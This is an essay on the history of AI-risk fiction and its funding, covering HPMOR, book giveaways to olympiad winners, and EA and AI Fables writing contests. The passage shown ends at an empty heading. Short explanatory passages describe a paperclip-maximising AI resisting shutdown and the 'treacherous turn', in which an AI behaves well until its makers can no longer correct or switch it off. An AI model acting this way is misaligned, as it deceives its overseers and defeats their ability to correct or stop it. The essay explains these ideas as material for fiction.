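# AI-risk fiction from accident to commission: contests, funded storytelling and whether they recruit researchers

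## What AI-risk fiction is and how funders came to pay for it

AI-risk fiction consists of stories, films, games and imagined worlds that convey how advanced artificial intelligence could go badly, or how people could avoid a disaster. The best-known early examples appeared free online between 2010 and 2017, and nobody commissioned them. Since about 2019, donors and institutes have paid for such work. They have bought books for prize-winning students, run writing contests, funded film awards and media grants and, since 2025, paid for stories meant to teach AI systems rather than people. Much of this interest goes back to one very long fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), and to the belief that it brought talented people into AI safety research.

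### Alignment and the people who worried about it early

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The field's most familiar argument is a very short story, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. In the version given by TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), someone gives a very capable AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns the available raw material into paperclips and resists being shut down, because a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips. Eventually it uses the atoms in human bodies too, though it has nothing against humans. The goal is deliberately dull. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* points out that paperclips carry none of the emotional load of curing cancer or winning a war, which makes it easier to see that a harmless-sounding goal can end in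 catastrophe if the system pursuing it is powerful enough.

Two overlapping communities took this problem seriously before most universities or companies did. The rationalist community is the group of readers and writers around LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on alignment. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many members came to believe that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of those ways, and the movement became a main source of money for AI safety.

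The research field was tiny. In a 2015 LessWrong thread, *Author's Note 119*, a commenter recalled Yudkowsky telling an EA conference the year before that only four people in the world worked full time on "friendly AI", an older name for alignment. They were Yudkowsky, two colleagues at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The commenter thought this definition too strict and asked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, who said that a fifth person, Paul Christiano, might count as half. A looser definition would have given a larger number, but still a small one. Established sciences get most of their recruits from university courses, but this field had to find them some other way, and it was so small that even one reader becoming a researcher noticeably increased its size. People in AI safety have therefore paid a lot of attention to how newcomers first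 hear of the subject.

### Three works that nobody ordered

Yudkowsky published HPMOR in installments from February 2010 to March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. Its version of Harry Potter, raised on science by an Oxford professor, tests magic by experiment. AI barely features in the plot, but the book belongs in this history because it led readers to Yudkowsky's other writing, and through that to AI risk.

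*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is a *My Little Pony* fan story set in a world like ours, where the ponies are a toy and cartoon franchise. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, the toy company Hasbro orders an online game, and the studio making it builds an AI princess whose one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". In launch notes on a LessWrong page headed *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), Iceman thanked the site's members who had helped edit the draft.

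*Universal Paperclips* (2017) turns Bostrom's thought experiment into a free browser game. Its designer, Frank Lantz, directed the Game Center at New York University, according to TechYes (2017). The player starts by clicking a button to make paperclips and ends up with mind-controlling drones and self-copying space probes. Lantz said that "you play an AI who makes paperclips", but the essayist in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* felt more like an amateur researcher who had lent a confined AI some computing power to rehearse an extinction.

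### How accidental was HPMOR?

It is common to speak of HPMOR's influence as a lucky accident. Yudkowsky's own statements support this only in part.

Yudkowsky was open from the start about wanting HPMOR to teach. In the science notes on its website, he explained the psychology and physics behind the early chapters and told readers that the best free way to learn almost everything Harry knows was to read the Sequences, his two years of blog posts on LessWrong. In October 2010, a blogger who had just finished ten chapters wrote a post also titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010). The blogger took the story for an "author tract" that Yudkowsky had probably written to spread these ideas, but enjoyed it anyway.

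It is harder to establish whether the story was meant to recruit researchers. The fullest account is Yudkowsky (2017), *Hero Licensing*, an imaginary conversation set in 2010 but mostly written in 2014. In it, the Yudkowsky of 2010 explains that a nonfiction book on rationality had bogged down, while the fan fiction came quickly, took little mental energy and filled his off hours. When a skeptic asks how this could help the world, he answers that nonfiction conveys facts while fiction conveys experiences, and that two years of blogging had not passed on enough real skill. He doesn't mention finding researchers, and the subject comes up only when a masked visitor from 2014 lists what the story has achieved, including a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad who came to several MIRI workshops. Asked how likely a success on that scale had seemed, the younger Yudkowsky says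 about 10%. The visitor also teases him for being careful not to say what he really hopes the story will do.

Yudkowsky was more open about the story when the serial ended. In HPMOR's *Author's Note 119* (2015), Yudkowsky calls it "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime". Later in the note, Yudkowsky gives the idea of recruiting olympiad contestants to alignment through a Harry Potter fan story as an example of a plan that is hard to justify briefly to an outsider. The blog Astral Codex Ten has since presented the novel as a deliberate project. In a passage that appears in Scene Wiki's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, it says Yudkowsky decided to write the novel for the sake of AI safety, against the advice of friends who thought it a poor use of time.

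But all these remarks about recruiting date from after it had begun to work, and in the dialogue Yudkowsky admits that hindsight could bias such an estimate. The safest reading is that he meant to teach reasoning and may have hoped for more, but did not state recruitment as his purpose at the outset.

Some money was involved, too. In a December 2013 progress report in HPMOR's *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101*, Yudkowsky told readers that "my employer" had set aside some working time for the next update. The same notes included requests for donations to MIRI, which the investor Peter Thiel had promised to match up to $250,000, and to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization closely tied to MIRI. But no sponsor told Yudkowsky what the story had to contain or achieve.

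That last point separates organic from commissioned fiction. Organic fiction is written without a funder ordering it and spreads because readers pass it on, whatever its author hoped to teach. Commissioned fiction is written in answer to a prize, a grant or a brief (the sponsor's written statement of what entries must contain and achieve). HPMOR is organic by this definition, despite its lessons and its fundraising.

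### Four ways of paying

A funder's cheapest option is to buy copies of a story that already exists, knowing how earlier readers took to it. In 2018 Russian fans raised about $175,000 to print a translation of HPMOR, and sent some of the copies to libraries and to schools as prizes for olympiad winners. The next year the Long-Term Future Fund, through which EA donors pool money for projects meant to protect the distant future, recommended $28,000 to give the book to winners of two mathematics olympiads. It is less certain whether the fund itself paid, because its recommendations that spring totaled $923,150, while the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives the payout as $875,150.

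In a prize contest, the sponsor first publishes a brief, then many people write and a few get paid. *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest* (Gertler, 2021) announced $22,000 in prizes for stories and creative nonfiction on EA themes, and named HPMOR among the works that had helped the movement grow. AI risk was only one of the suggested subjects. Entrants could also submit older work, or somebody else's, so a winning story might not have been written for the contest. The following year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in its *Worldbuilding competition*. It asked teams to design a detailed and consistent future in which stories could take place, rather than finished stories.

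Funders award a grant before the work exists, so they have to judge the maker rather than a finished piece. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. The videos are explanation, not fiction, but later media grants use the same arrangement. EA has also supported writers in looser ways. *The Real Fanfic Is The Friends We Made Along The Way*, Brodski's comic story about an almost aligned AI, began at Ink at the Abbey, an EA writing retreat in 2022.

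The newest kind of commission, which began in 2025, is fiction meant to train language models, whether or not people enjoy it. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, including decades of stories in which machines turn on people. Some sponsors therefore pay for stories in which AI systems behave well, hoping that models trained on them will behave better.

The table sets the early works beside the projects that established paid distribution and prizes.

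| Year | Project | Who paid | Sum | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | HPMOR | No sponsor; some working time from Yudkowsky's employer | – | Convey the experience of thinking rationally |
| 2012 | *Friendship Is Optimal* | No sponsor | – | – |
| 2017 | *Universal Paperclips* | No sponsor | – | – |
| 2018 | Russian printing of HPMOR | 7,278 crowdfunding backers | 11.4 million rubles (about $175,000) | Print the translation in three volumes |
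| 2019 | HPMOR for olympiad winners | Long-Term Future Fund (recommended) | $28,000 | Give copies to winners of the 2019 European Girls' and 2020 International Mathematical Olympiads |
| 2021 | EA Forum Creative Writing Contest | Centre for Effective Altruism ($10,000) and Owen Cotton-Barratt ($12,000) | $22,000 | Inspire readers, in a single sitting, to find out more about EA |
| 2022 | Worldbuilding competition | Future of Life Institute | Up to $100,000 | Inspire positive and plausible visions of a future with AI |

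### What a story is supposed to do

Sponsors of this work want at least three different things, and often ask for several at once.

One aim is to recruit people who go on to sustained research on AI safety. Most readers whom a novel leaves worried about AI will never do such research. But a story can succeed at recruiting with a very small audience if it reaches the right people, which is the reason for giving books to olympiad winners.

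The success of fiction meant to inform the public depends on how many people it informs. A film that gives a million viewers a roughly correct idea of the danger succeeds even if none of them changes career.

The third aim is to widen the range of futures people can imagine. The Future of Life Institute complained that media depictions of the future were overwhelmingly dystopian, and wanted worlds that people might wish to live in. Such a story could broaden the imagination of readers who already know all about AI risk but have never pictured things going well.

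The sponsors' own announcements mix these aims together. Gertler wanted stories good enough to send a reader on to an introductory EA course, which is a step toward recruitment. In the same post, Gertler also hoped to reach the general public with a story about AI risk catchy enough to replace paperclips as the scenario everyone thinks of. The Future of Life Institute hoped that its imagined worlds would also lead to real initiatives to steer the technology. People even argued over the purpose of the 2019 book giveaway. A critic judged it as a way to get olympiad contestants working on the long-term future or involved with the existing community, and a defender replied that recruiting them into EA should not be the aim. This vagueness is a problem because a sponsor with three aims can nearly always point to one that seems to have gone well.

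### Where the views part

People who disagree about commissioned stories disagree, underneath, about three matters of fact.

The first is how many researchers fiction brought in, and how many of them would have arrived without it. The second number, the counterfactual effect, is much harder to get. In the 2015 LessWrong thread, one reader doubted that HPMOR had drawn in a substantial share of the field. The commenter who had reported the count of four replied that there were so few researchers that one could ask them all.

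HPMOR found readers on a fan fiction site where most visitors had come for Harry Potter. The 2021 contest, by contrast, encouraged entrants to publish on the EA movement's own forum, where readers already accepted most of what the stories had to say. A sponsor can spend a good deal of money on a sympathetic audience without noticing, because those are the readers who respond.

The remaining disagreement is over whether writing to a brief weakens a story. Yudkowsky's experience gives some reason to fear it might. He wrote the first 365,000 words of HPMOR in nine months, alongside other work, and then slowed badly. In a 2015 note, he blamed, among other things, committing to a schedule and thinking of the story as something other people were holding to a standard. But this is one author's account of pressure from readers, and no sponsor was involved. Gertler, on the other hand, thought a contest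 might get people to write things they would otherwise never have written.

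## The case that the story must come first: Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

The most cautious view is that funders shouldn't commission fiction. On this view, a novel brings people into a field because they read it for pleasure and pick up its way of thinking, and funders can't reliably get such a book by asking for one. They can avoid paying for failures by waiting until a book has visibly changed some readers' lives, then spending their money on finding more readers like them.

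People who hold this view nearly always have HPMOR in mind. Oliver Habryka made the fullest case for it in 2019, when he recommended that the Long-Term Future Fund pay for copies for mathematics olympiad contestants. Habryka was one of the fund's managers and worked on LessWrong, so he knew many of the readers he was describing. He tried to explain why this particular book might change what a talented teenager goes on to do, but he didn't compare buying copies with commissioning new books.

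### How the novel is supposed to teach

Habryka's first point in the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up was that fiction can show thinking from inside a character's head. A textbook presents the results of good reasoning, usually without the wrong turns. In HPMOR, readers follow Harry as he forms a guess, works out what he ought to see if it is right, and gives it up when he sees something else. In one chapter, Harry suspects that the words of spells work only because wizards believe in them. He tests this by having his classmate Hermione Granger cast spells she doesn't know, after giving her false information about some of them, and soon learns that the exact pronunciation matters, whatever the caster believes.

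Habryka also argued that the plot depends on the science. His examples included genetics, research on cognitive biases, and Bayesian reasoning, which means adjusting how strongly one believes something as evidence comes in. In the genetics example, Draco Malfoy has grown up believing that marriages with non-magical families are weakening the wizards. Harry gets him to collect figures on the children of Squibs, people of wizard descent who can't do magic. About a quarter of the children are wizards, the proportion a single recessive gene would produce, and Draco has to give up his belief. A reader who skipped the genetics wouldn't understand why he changes sides.

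Because the story's world follows rules, readers can work out what is coming. Near the end of the serial, in 2015, Yudkowsky left Harry surrounded by armed enemies and gave readers about 60 hours to find a way out, warning that the ending would be shorter and sadder if they failed. Habryka thought this taught the most useful habit, treating the world as understandable in principle. He believed that lacking this habit was one of the main things that keep people from affecting the long-term future.

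Finally, the characters care about all of humanity, including its distant future, and act on that concern. Harry drives off the Dementors, which represent death in this version, by thinking of a future in which people have defeated death. Habryka wanted readers who could reason well and would also feel partly responsible for humanity's fate.

His evidence that this works came mostly from people he knew. He wrote that a substantial number of the top people in his community had come to it through a deep connection with the book, including some who were receiving grants in the same round and some who were helping to award them. In a separate note on MIRI, he listed HPMOR among the main reasons that a community concerned with existential risk exists. He was well placed to know how people in the community had come to it, but he couldn't observe readers who enjoyed the book and never joined, and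 he estimated that it has had hundreds of thousands of readers. He also relied on his own reading of how the book teaches, not on experiments in narrative persuasion.

The book's supporters don't fully agree about why it works. Mikhail Samin organized the crowdfunded Russian printing and described what happened to it in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025). When a commenter suggested that the book's insights matter less than its being a fun way into related ideas, Samin agreed that most of the impact came from that attraction. If HPMOR works by training people to think, few other books could replace it. But if it works by making a set of ideas attractive, any sufficiently enjoyable story might do the same, and a funder has less reason to insist on this one.

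### One reader's path

Habryka didn't say which colleagues he meant, but one reader has described the path publicly. Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2023). She was ambitious and felt out of place at her suburban Massachusetts high school, and she told the magazine that the book appeals to "smart outsiders". She sought out Yudkowsky's other writing, which introduced her to his argument that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades and to the rationalist community that had formed around his work. Her interest in rationalism then drew her toward effective altruism.

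The article criticizes the community Joseph found, calling effective altruism infamous for its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire. That makes the account more useful as evidence, because the magazine had no interest in flattering the novel. Still, a journalist will look for a clear and vivid opening example, and a teenager who reads a very long book about the scientific method four times might have found Yudkowsky's essays some other way.

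The order of events in Joseph's case matters more than the case itself. A donor who buys copies of the novel funds only the first step Joseph took, and the rest depends on what a curious reader finds next. In Russia, for instance, volunteers had translated Yudkowsky's Sequences as well as the novel, so a reader there who looked for more would have found it.

### $28,000 for olympiad contestants

The plan Habryka was defending came from Mikhail Yagudin of EA Russia. The $28,000 was for prizes at the girls' olympiad in Kyiv in 2019 and the international one in Saint Petersburg in 2020. The grant's title mentions winners, but the fund later clarified that the books were for all of the roughly 650 participants. That is about $43 per person for a set of some 2,000 pages.

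Habryka liked the audience as much as the book. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence and, he thought, weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants are also young, and most haven't yet chosen a university. Interested readers could go on to SPARC and ESPR, summer programs that already taught reasoning skills to mathematically gifted teenagers. He later cited these programs as a reason for preferring mathematics olympiads to engineering contests.

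The strongest argument for the plan is a cost comparison that Habryka didn't spell out. In the same round, the fund gave $30,000 each to several individual researchers, including Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on alignment. If the books led one extra contestant in 650 (0.15%) to take up such work, the fund would have gained a researcher for less than it was paying to support one. This comparison slightly favors the books, since a new researcher also needs a salary. An effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect. Someone would have had to follow all 650 contestants for years and then work out whether the one who became a researcher would have done so anyway.

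The fund didn't pay, because a private donor covered the cost while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, was still deciding. This accounts for $28,000 of the gap between what the fund's managers recommended that spring and what the fund paid out. The other $20,000 was for an unrelated grant that the Centre did not approve.

The recommendation still drew a long public argument. One critic objected that the grant felt right to its supporters but lacked the evidence and careful analysis that effective altruists claim to demand. The critic argued that several books would be cheaper and more relevant for interesting contestants in effective altruism, and that a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free online. Olympiad contestants were also, in the critic's view, the people who least needed to be taught reasoning. The critic also worried about how the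 grant would look to a newcomer deciding whether to take the movement seriously.

Habryka and others had a good answer to the point about cheaper books. The olympiads' organizers would be handing out the prizes, and some of them had read HPMOR and liked it, but they would probably have turned down a book that promoted a movement. So the realistic alternative to HPMOR was no book at all. This also answered the critic's worry that the grant was displacing another sponsor's money. Yagudin explained that he had only asked the organizers whether they would like the books if someone paid for them.

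The two sides disagreed about reasoning. Ben Pace, who defended the grant, had known students at Oxford who could calculate very well but couldn't apply the mathematics to a practical problem or explain what they had done. He thought that thinking clearly about important questions was a separate skill, and that HPMOR taught it to some people. Habryka said the same from his experience teaching olympiad winners at SPARC. These are reasonable impressions, but neither had compared contestants who had read the book with contestants who hadn't.

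On evidence, Habryka replied more generally that grantmakers should back whatever they believe will do the most good, even when they can't pass on all their reasons to outsiders, and then explain as much as they can. He pointed out that his explanation of this grant was one of the three longest he had written for that round. That is a fair defense of how he made the decision, but it gives a donor who has never met the people he was thinking of little reason to agree with him.

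The prize also raised an awkward question about what the contestants would understand. Habryka didn't want it to recruit high school students into the movement, but Yagudin's application mentioned adding a leaflet on effective altruism and rationality. When the critic complained that the novel had little to do with effective altruism, Yagudin shared the concern and hoped the leaflet and the summer programs would make up for it. He also said that, to avoid risking the movement's reputation, he hadn't approached the organizers as an effective altruist. The book was acceptable as a prize partly because it didn't look like recruitment material, but some of the people behind the plan hoped it would recruit.

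### What became of the plan

Yagudin had little time before the Kyiv event but expected to have time to try improvements before the one in Saint Petersburg. One commenter had suggested giving contestants only the first volume and spending the money saved on an audio version and a guide to further reading. A defender of the full set replied that it made a more impressive prize and that people could lend it. This person had lent a printed copy to at least five people, perhaps one of whom would have read the book from a link. A trial with two versions of the prize could have settled the question at almost no extra cost.

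Then the pandemic came. Samin later wrote that the 2020 olympiad was cancelled and that the recipients should have returned most of the money. But it was not cancelled. The encyclopedia article *International Math Olympiad* gives 1980 as the only year without a contest since the first one in 1959, and Russia hosted in both 2020 and 2021 because the United States gave up the 2021 event. In 2020, however, the contestants sat the papers in their own countries, so nobody could hand them a heavy set of books at a ceremony in Saint Petersburg. Someone would have had to mail the sets to about a hundred countries. There seems to be no public account of whether anyone did this, kept the books for later, or returned the money, or of what the contestants in Kyiv thought of their copies.

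Habryka had called the team the weakest part of his argument. He didn't know Yagudin, and was reassured partly by hearing that the applicants were coordinating with the people behind the successful Russian printing. Samin, who led that printing, says this was false and that he was surprised to learn of the grant in 2019. The grant was the best-known attempt to spread HPMOR with charitable money, but it has left no evidence about whether giving away the book works.

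### The same book in Bangalore

The argument over the grant put off another funder. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs a grants program for his readers' projects, received a proposal to give copies of HPMOR to students in Bangalore. He thought a surprising number of people had come to the rationalist and effective altruist communities through the book, and said someone had calculated that handing out copies was a very cheap way to grow them. He turned the proposal down anyway because, he wrote, the last attempt had made a lot of people angry about charity money going to fan fiction, and he hated having people angry at him. He suggested that one of his readers might fund it instead.

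One reader, Aditya Arpitha Prasad, asked for between $4,500 and $9,000 to print 300 to 600 copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Prasad posted the request, *Let the kids read, we need to raise the sanity waterline*, on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable work. Prasad was a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science, had already helped to run alignment workshops at Indian universities, and hoped that people would read 85% of the copies to the end. Prasad eventually printed 196 copies for about $1,300, or less than $7 each. About half went to students at two institutes in Delhi, where Prasad gave talks on the risks of AI.

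In the final report, Prasad wrote that fewer people than expected had requested a copy through the form, that readers hadn't passed the book around their networks as hoped, and that the giveaway had at times felt forced. A few people loved the book, but Prasad concluded that the approach "does not scale easily" and stopped. Prasad had earlier moved the giveaways toward elite universities and events for effective altruists, LessWrong readers and forecasters, where people were already close to being interested. This made each copy more likely to be read, but more copies went to people who were already sympathetic, for whom a free book makes the least difference.

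Samin had warned of something like this in a comment on Manifund. He thought that giving printed copies to random people was probably not worth the money. In Russia, he explained, students had to be interested enough to fill in a form, and they had usually heard of the book from someone they respected. Well-known science communicators, literary critics and a trainer of olympiad teams had all endorsed it. He had no idea how anyone could get similar results without such endorsements. If he's right, buying copies works mainly where a story already has a reputation, and a donor can't buy that by the box. (He also warned that J. K. Rowling now limits printed fan fiction to 25 copies, which could make a large giveaway illegal.)

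### Twenty-one thousand copies in Russian

The Russian printing is by far the larger test. The crowdfunding campaign paid for about 21,000 copies, and roughly 11,000 went to its backers. In December 2022, Samin's team began sending spare copies to students who had won prizes at Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. By January 2025, according to Samin, about 1,500 winners had received one. More than 60 had won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad or its counterpart in computing. Another 2,126 copies had gone to libraries that asked for them, and about 6,000 were still in storage.

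This was much cheaper per reader than Yagudin's plan because the backers had already paid for the printing. Delivery cost around $5 a copy, so reaching 1,500 winners would have cost about $7,500. By then the team had used up the campaign's money and spent about 2.2 million rubles of its own on postage and on two nonfiction books to accompany the novel, *Human Compatible*, about keeping control of AI, and *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival. Many students asked for one or both, which makes it harder to determine what effect HPMOR had by itself.

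Samin expected talented students to read the novel, share it with friends and adopt some of its values. The team would then write to them about 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, and some would find a cause that interested them. The team first planned to translate the 80,000 Hours material before giving away the novels. But a new Russian law against mentions of LGBTQ people in books made them unsure how long they could legally distribute HPMOR, so they sent the books out first.

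Samin wrote in 2025 that the only follow-up had been an email telling some recipients who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows. He had no time to do more, and the other Russian speakers in the movement were busy. He asked for a volunteer to go through the list of medalists, send the promising ones a short summary of the danger from AI and offer them a call. He thought that for most Russian-speaking researchers this would be a slightly better use of time than the technical alignment work they would otherwise be doing.

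Two medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad replied to him. One didn't think science olympiad medalists were an especially useful audience, and saw no value in giving this novel to people who might become alignment researchers. The other had come into AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, and called the plan extremely reasonable. The second reply is good evidence that the novel influenced at least one person of the kind Samin wanted to reach. But that person had found it long before anyone was mailing it to olympiad winners.

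The same is true of Samin's boldest claim, that nearly everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety came to it because of HPMOR. He called this anecdotal, and he is more likely than most people to hear from researchers who love the book. Even if the claim is correct, many of those researchers must have read the novel free online before the giveaway began in December 2022, so it would be strong evidence of the novel's influence but little evidence of what the printed copies added. Samin also mentioned a gold medalist in computing who had just contacted him while working through ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. This example is closer to the evidence a funder would want, but he didn't say whether the medalist had received one of the books.

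Some people disliked the whole approach. When *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* also appeared on LessWrong, one commenter called it a "cult tactic" to pick out high-value targets and get them to help a community. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose. His procedure was in some ways more open than the 2019 plan, since every student who got a book had asked for it. But he preferred sending books directly to students over stocking school libraries because it gave his team the students' contact details, and students who asked for a free novel may not have expected a call about their careers.

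### What the ratings measure

In May 2026 the organizers published some of their readers' opinions in a LessWrong post, *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. More than half of the people who rated the book gave it 10 out of 10. The organizers had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a results page from their data, and they warned that some details other than the data might be wrong. They still had about 5,500 copies and were still asking for ideas about what to do with the copies and the readers.

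Over half is a remarkable share for any novel, but the respondents were not a random sample of olympiad winners. They had heard of the offer, often through media run by people who admired the book, filled in a form to request a copy, and then chosen to send in a rating. Some had read the story online before requesting it. At each step, people who wouldn't enjoy 2,000 pages of Harry Potter fan fiction were more likely to drop out. The organizers didn't mention in the post how many people they had asked or how many had answered, and what the result means depends heavily on both numbers. If 300 of the 1,500 winners replied and 160 of them gave full marks, the headline would be true, but the known enthusiasts would make up about 11% of the students who got the book.

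Even a perfect score from every recipient would not be evidence of recruitment. Readers can love HPMOR as a comedy or a mystery and never look up its author. Others may read Yudkowsky's essays and disagree, or come to worry about AI but carry on with a career in physics. Joseph took at least two more steps after enjoying the book, and the rating doesn't measure them. The rating does support the first part of the argument for distribution, that many gifted teenagers who choose this story like it very much.

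Samin's team could learn a good deal more by writing to the 1,500 people it can reach and asking what they are working on now, when they first heard about AI risk, and whether they had read HPMOR before the parcel came. The team could also randomly choose which readers get the call Samin proposed from a researcher, then check a few years later whether those readers were more likely to have taken up work on AI risk. This trial would measure the effect of the call, not the book. But Samin's plan always depended on the call as a second step, and so far almost nobody has tried it.

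## The case that prizes can find the next influential story

Supporters of writing prizes would rather pay for more attempts than wait for a book to become influential, which may take a long time. HPMOR began in 2010, and its admirers are still handing out the same novel. A few stories have had very large effects, most have had none, and nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed. Many writers will enter a contest for a chance at a few thousand dollars, so a sponsor can collect dozens of stories for less than a researcher's salary, and a single success could justify the whole expense.

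On this view, the quality of the average entry hardly matters, because only the best one counts. This also makes the argument difficult to test, since a contest that yields 30 forgettable stories is the usual result even if the argument is right.

### The 2021 contest

Gertler argued for the EA Forum Creative Writing Contest from precedent, citing HPMOR and three short works. The first was the philosopher Peter Singer's essay about a drowning child, which Gertler thought had probably done more to launch effective altruism than any other piece of writing. The second was *500 Million, But Not A Single One More*, a piece about smallpox that speakers had read aloud to halls of several hundred people. The third was Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, a story about accepting death too easily. It had apparently made a great impression on one prominent entrepreneur, who went on to give tens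 of millions of dollars to causes close to the movement. If so, a story can have a very large effect by reaching one reader.

But all four works succeeded, so a sponsor can't learn from them how many earnest fables changed nobody's mind. None is known to have come out of a contest. HPMOR is an especially poor precedent for a contest in single-sitting stories, since Gertler complained that most fiction of this kind takes dozens of chapters to reveal its ideas. The three short works fit the contest better, but none is about AI.

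Entrants had about seven weeks. Gertler advertised through the Centre for Effective Altruism's channels, wrote to individual writers and posted in a Reddit group for "rational fiction", stories in which characters solve problems by thinking clearly. The five judges were Gertler, the journalist Kelsey Piper and three writers of online fiction. Anyone who recommended another person's work would receive $150 if it won a main prize or $50 for an honorable mention.

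The original rules discouraged some of the writers the contest most needed. Entrants had to post their stories on the forum, and a science fiction author pointed out that magazines would then treat the stories as already published. Few magazines buy reprints, and those that do pay perhaps a seventh of the usual price, so a story that didn't win would lose most of its market value. Gertler offered to let losing entrants take their posts down, but the author explained that this wouldn't help. Another writer said they probably wouldn't enter without a private option. About three weeks into the contest, Gertler added a private submission form, and the winner of the $10,000 first prize entered through it.

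After the deadline, Gertler told an entrant that each judge had about 35 submissions, so the total was between roughly 35 and 175, depending on how many judges read each one. Gertler (2021) named 15 winners in *Creative Writing Contest*. Two stories tied for second place, so the judges added a prize to keep a promise to nonfiction writers. The listed awards came to $24,000 instead of the advertised $22,000.

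First prize went to *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing*, by a writer using the name atb. Death comes for a witch in a Melbourne café and finds that she has protected herself with a spell made of her memories. To undo the spell, Death has to live through them. In one, a small boy takes the blame for something he didn't do. In another, she watches a sheep die badly on a farm and gives up meat. The witch knows she can't survive, but she hopes that living her memories will change Death slightly, and that if enough people do the same over the centuries, Death will one day be persuaded to spare anyone who isn't ready to go. She gives up the spell in exchange for three extra hours of life for a stranger. Some weeks later, Death waits beside an old man's hospital bed for his son to arrive, and gives the old man four extra hours instead of three.

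Several readers wrote that this moving story had made them cry, but it has nothing to do with AI. Of the three entries that shared second prize, one follows a healer who can't treat everyone and another is about a supervolcano eruption, so at least three of the four best-paid works were about something other than AI. That isn't a failing, since the contest was for EA writing in general, but a sponsor who wanted the next influential story about AI got far fewer attempts for the money than the number of entries suggests.

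Jackson Wagner, who later won one of the second prizes, doubted that anyone could write the successor to the paperclip story that Gertler hoped for. The paperclip story sounds absurd until a listener understands that an extremely capable AI can have any goal at all, and then it all makes sense. People easily mistake more plausible stories, about an arms race or an AI that drugs everyone into happiness, for the usual Hollywood tales of evil robots and badly worded wishes. Wagner thought the field had more use for well-made, medium-length stories for people who had already heard about the paperclips.

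The sponsors had budgeted for finding a good story, but they had no plan for the winners and no budget for getting people to read them. Gertler had left the Centre for Effective Altruism by the time the results came out, and he handed the details to a successor. In the comments, one reader offered up to $1,500 of their own money for good recordings of the winning stories, because they believed the audio version of HPMOR had helped it spread. Another reader recorded the first-prize story for a podcast.

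### A contest for fables about AI

The next contest dealt only with AI. It grew out of *AI Fables*, a March 2023 post by a fiction writer calling themselves Bard, which asked what stories about AI should convey. Bard (2023) was "allergic to propaganda" and preferred to give readers smaller ideas they could use to reach their own conclusions, rather than tell them, for example, that the world isn't ready. Bard argued that people tend to imagine other minds as human, so a story that shows humans meeting something alien may correct this habit better than a factual statement would.

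Damon Sasi, who writes online fiction as Daystar Eld and had been a judge in 2021, proposed a competition in a comment and then organized it. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* (Daystar Eld, 2023) offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500, and said that some entrants might also get a place at a writing retreat in Oxford. The judges would read only the first 6,000 words, but would accept outlines and overlook spelling mistakes. The brief called for stories that didn't moralize, and it included most of Bard's list of ideas.

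One is inner misalignment. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behavior that scores well. If they reward the wrong thing, the result is outer misalignment, as when a genie grants a wish to the letter. Inner misalignment can happen even when they reward the right thing, because the system may pick up a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. Suppose a robot learns to find its way out of practice mazes in which every exit is green. It may have learned to look for green things rather than exits, and nobody will know until it enters a maze with a red exit. Bard could think of plenty of old stories about genies and golems that illustrate outer misalignment, and hoped somebody would write one about inner misalignment.

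The other is the treacherous turn, when an AI that has always behaved well stops doing so because its makers can no longer correct it or switch it off. While the system is weak, they could do either if it revealed a goal they disliked, so behaving well serves that goal. A safe system and a dangerous one that is biding its time could therefore both have a long record of good behavior.

A list like this can go out of date. Under Bard's post, one commenter who had written genie stories called them a relic of the years before deep learning, when it still seemed possible that people would choose what an AI wanted. In their view, nobody can now give a superintelligence a particular goal, so a story about choosing the wrong wish prepares readers for a situation they will never face. Someone else replied that the lesson about careful wishes still mattered. A sponsor who commissions a fable about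 a technical idea is also betting that researchers will still believe the idea when people read the fable.

Sasi received between 33 and 40 entries, depending on how one counts, over about two months. The September retreat produced about 21 more stories and scripts. The contest cost between $75 and $91 per entry in prize money, compared with at least $137 in 2021. Nearly every entry this time was about AI. Alexander Wales, another of the 2021 judges, won second prize for a story about people deferring to a machine whose decisions are nearly always better than theirs. A writer called dr_s won third prize for two fables, one of which reworks the magic mirror from *Snow White*.

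### A golem that passes every test

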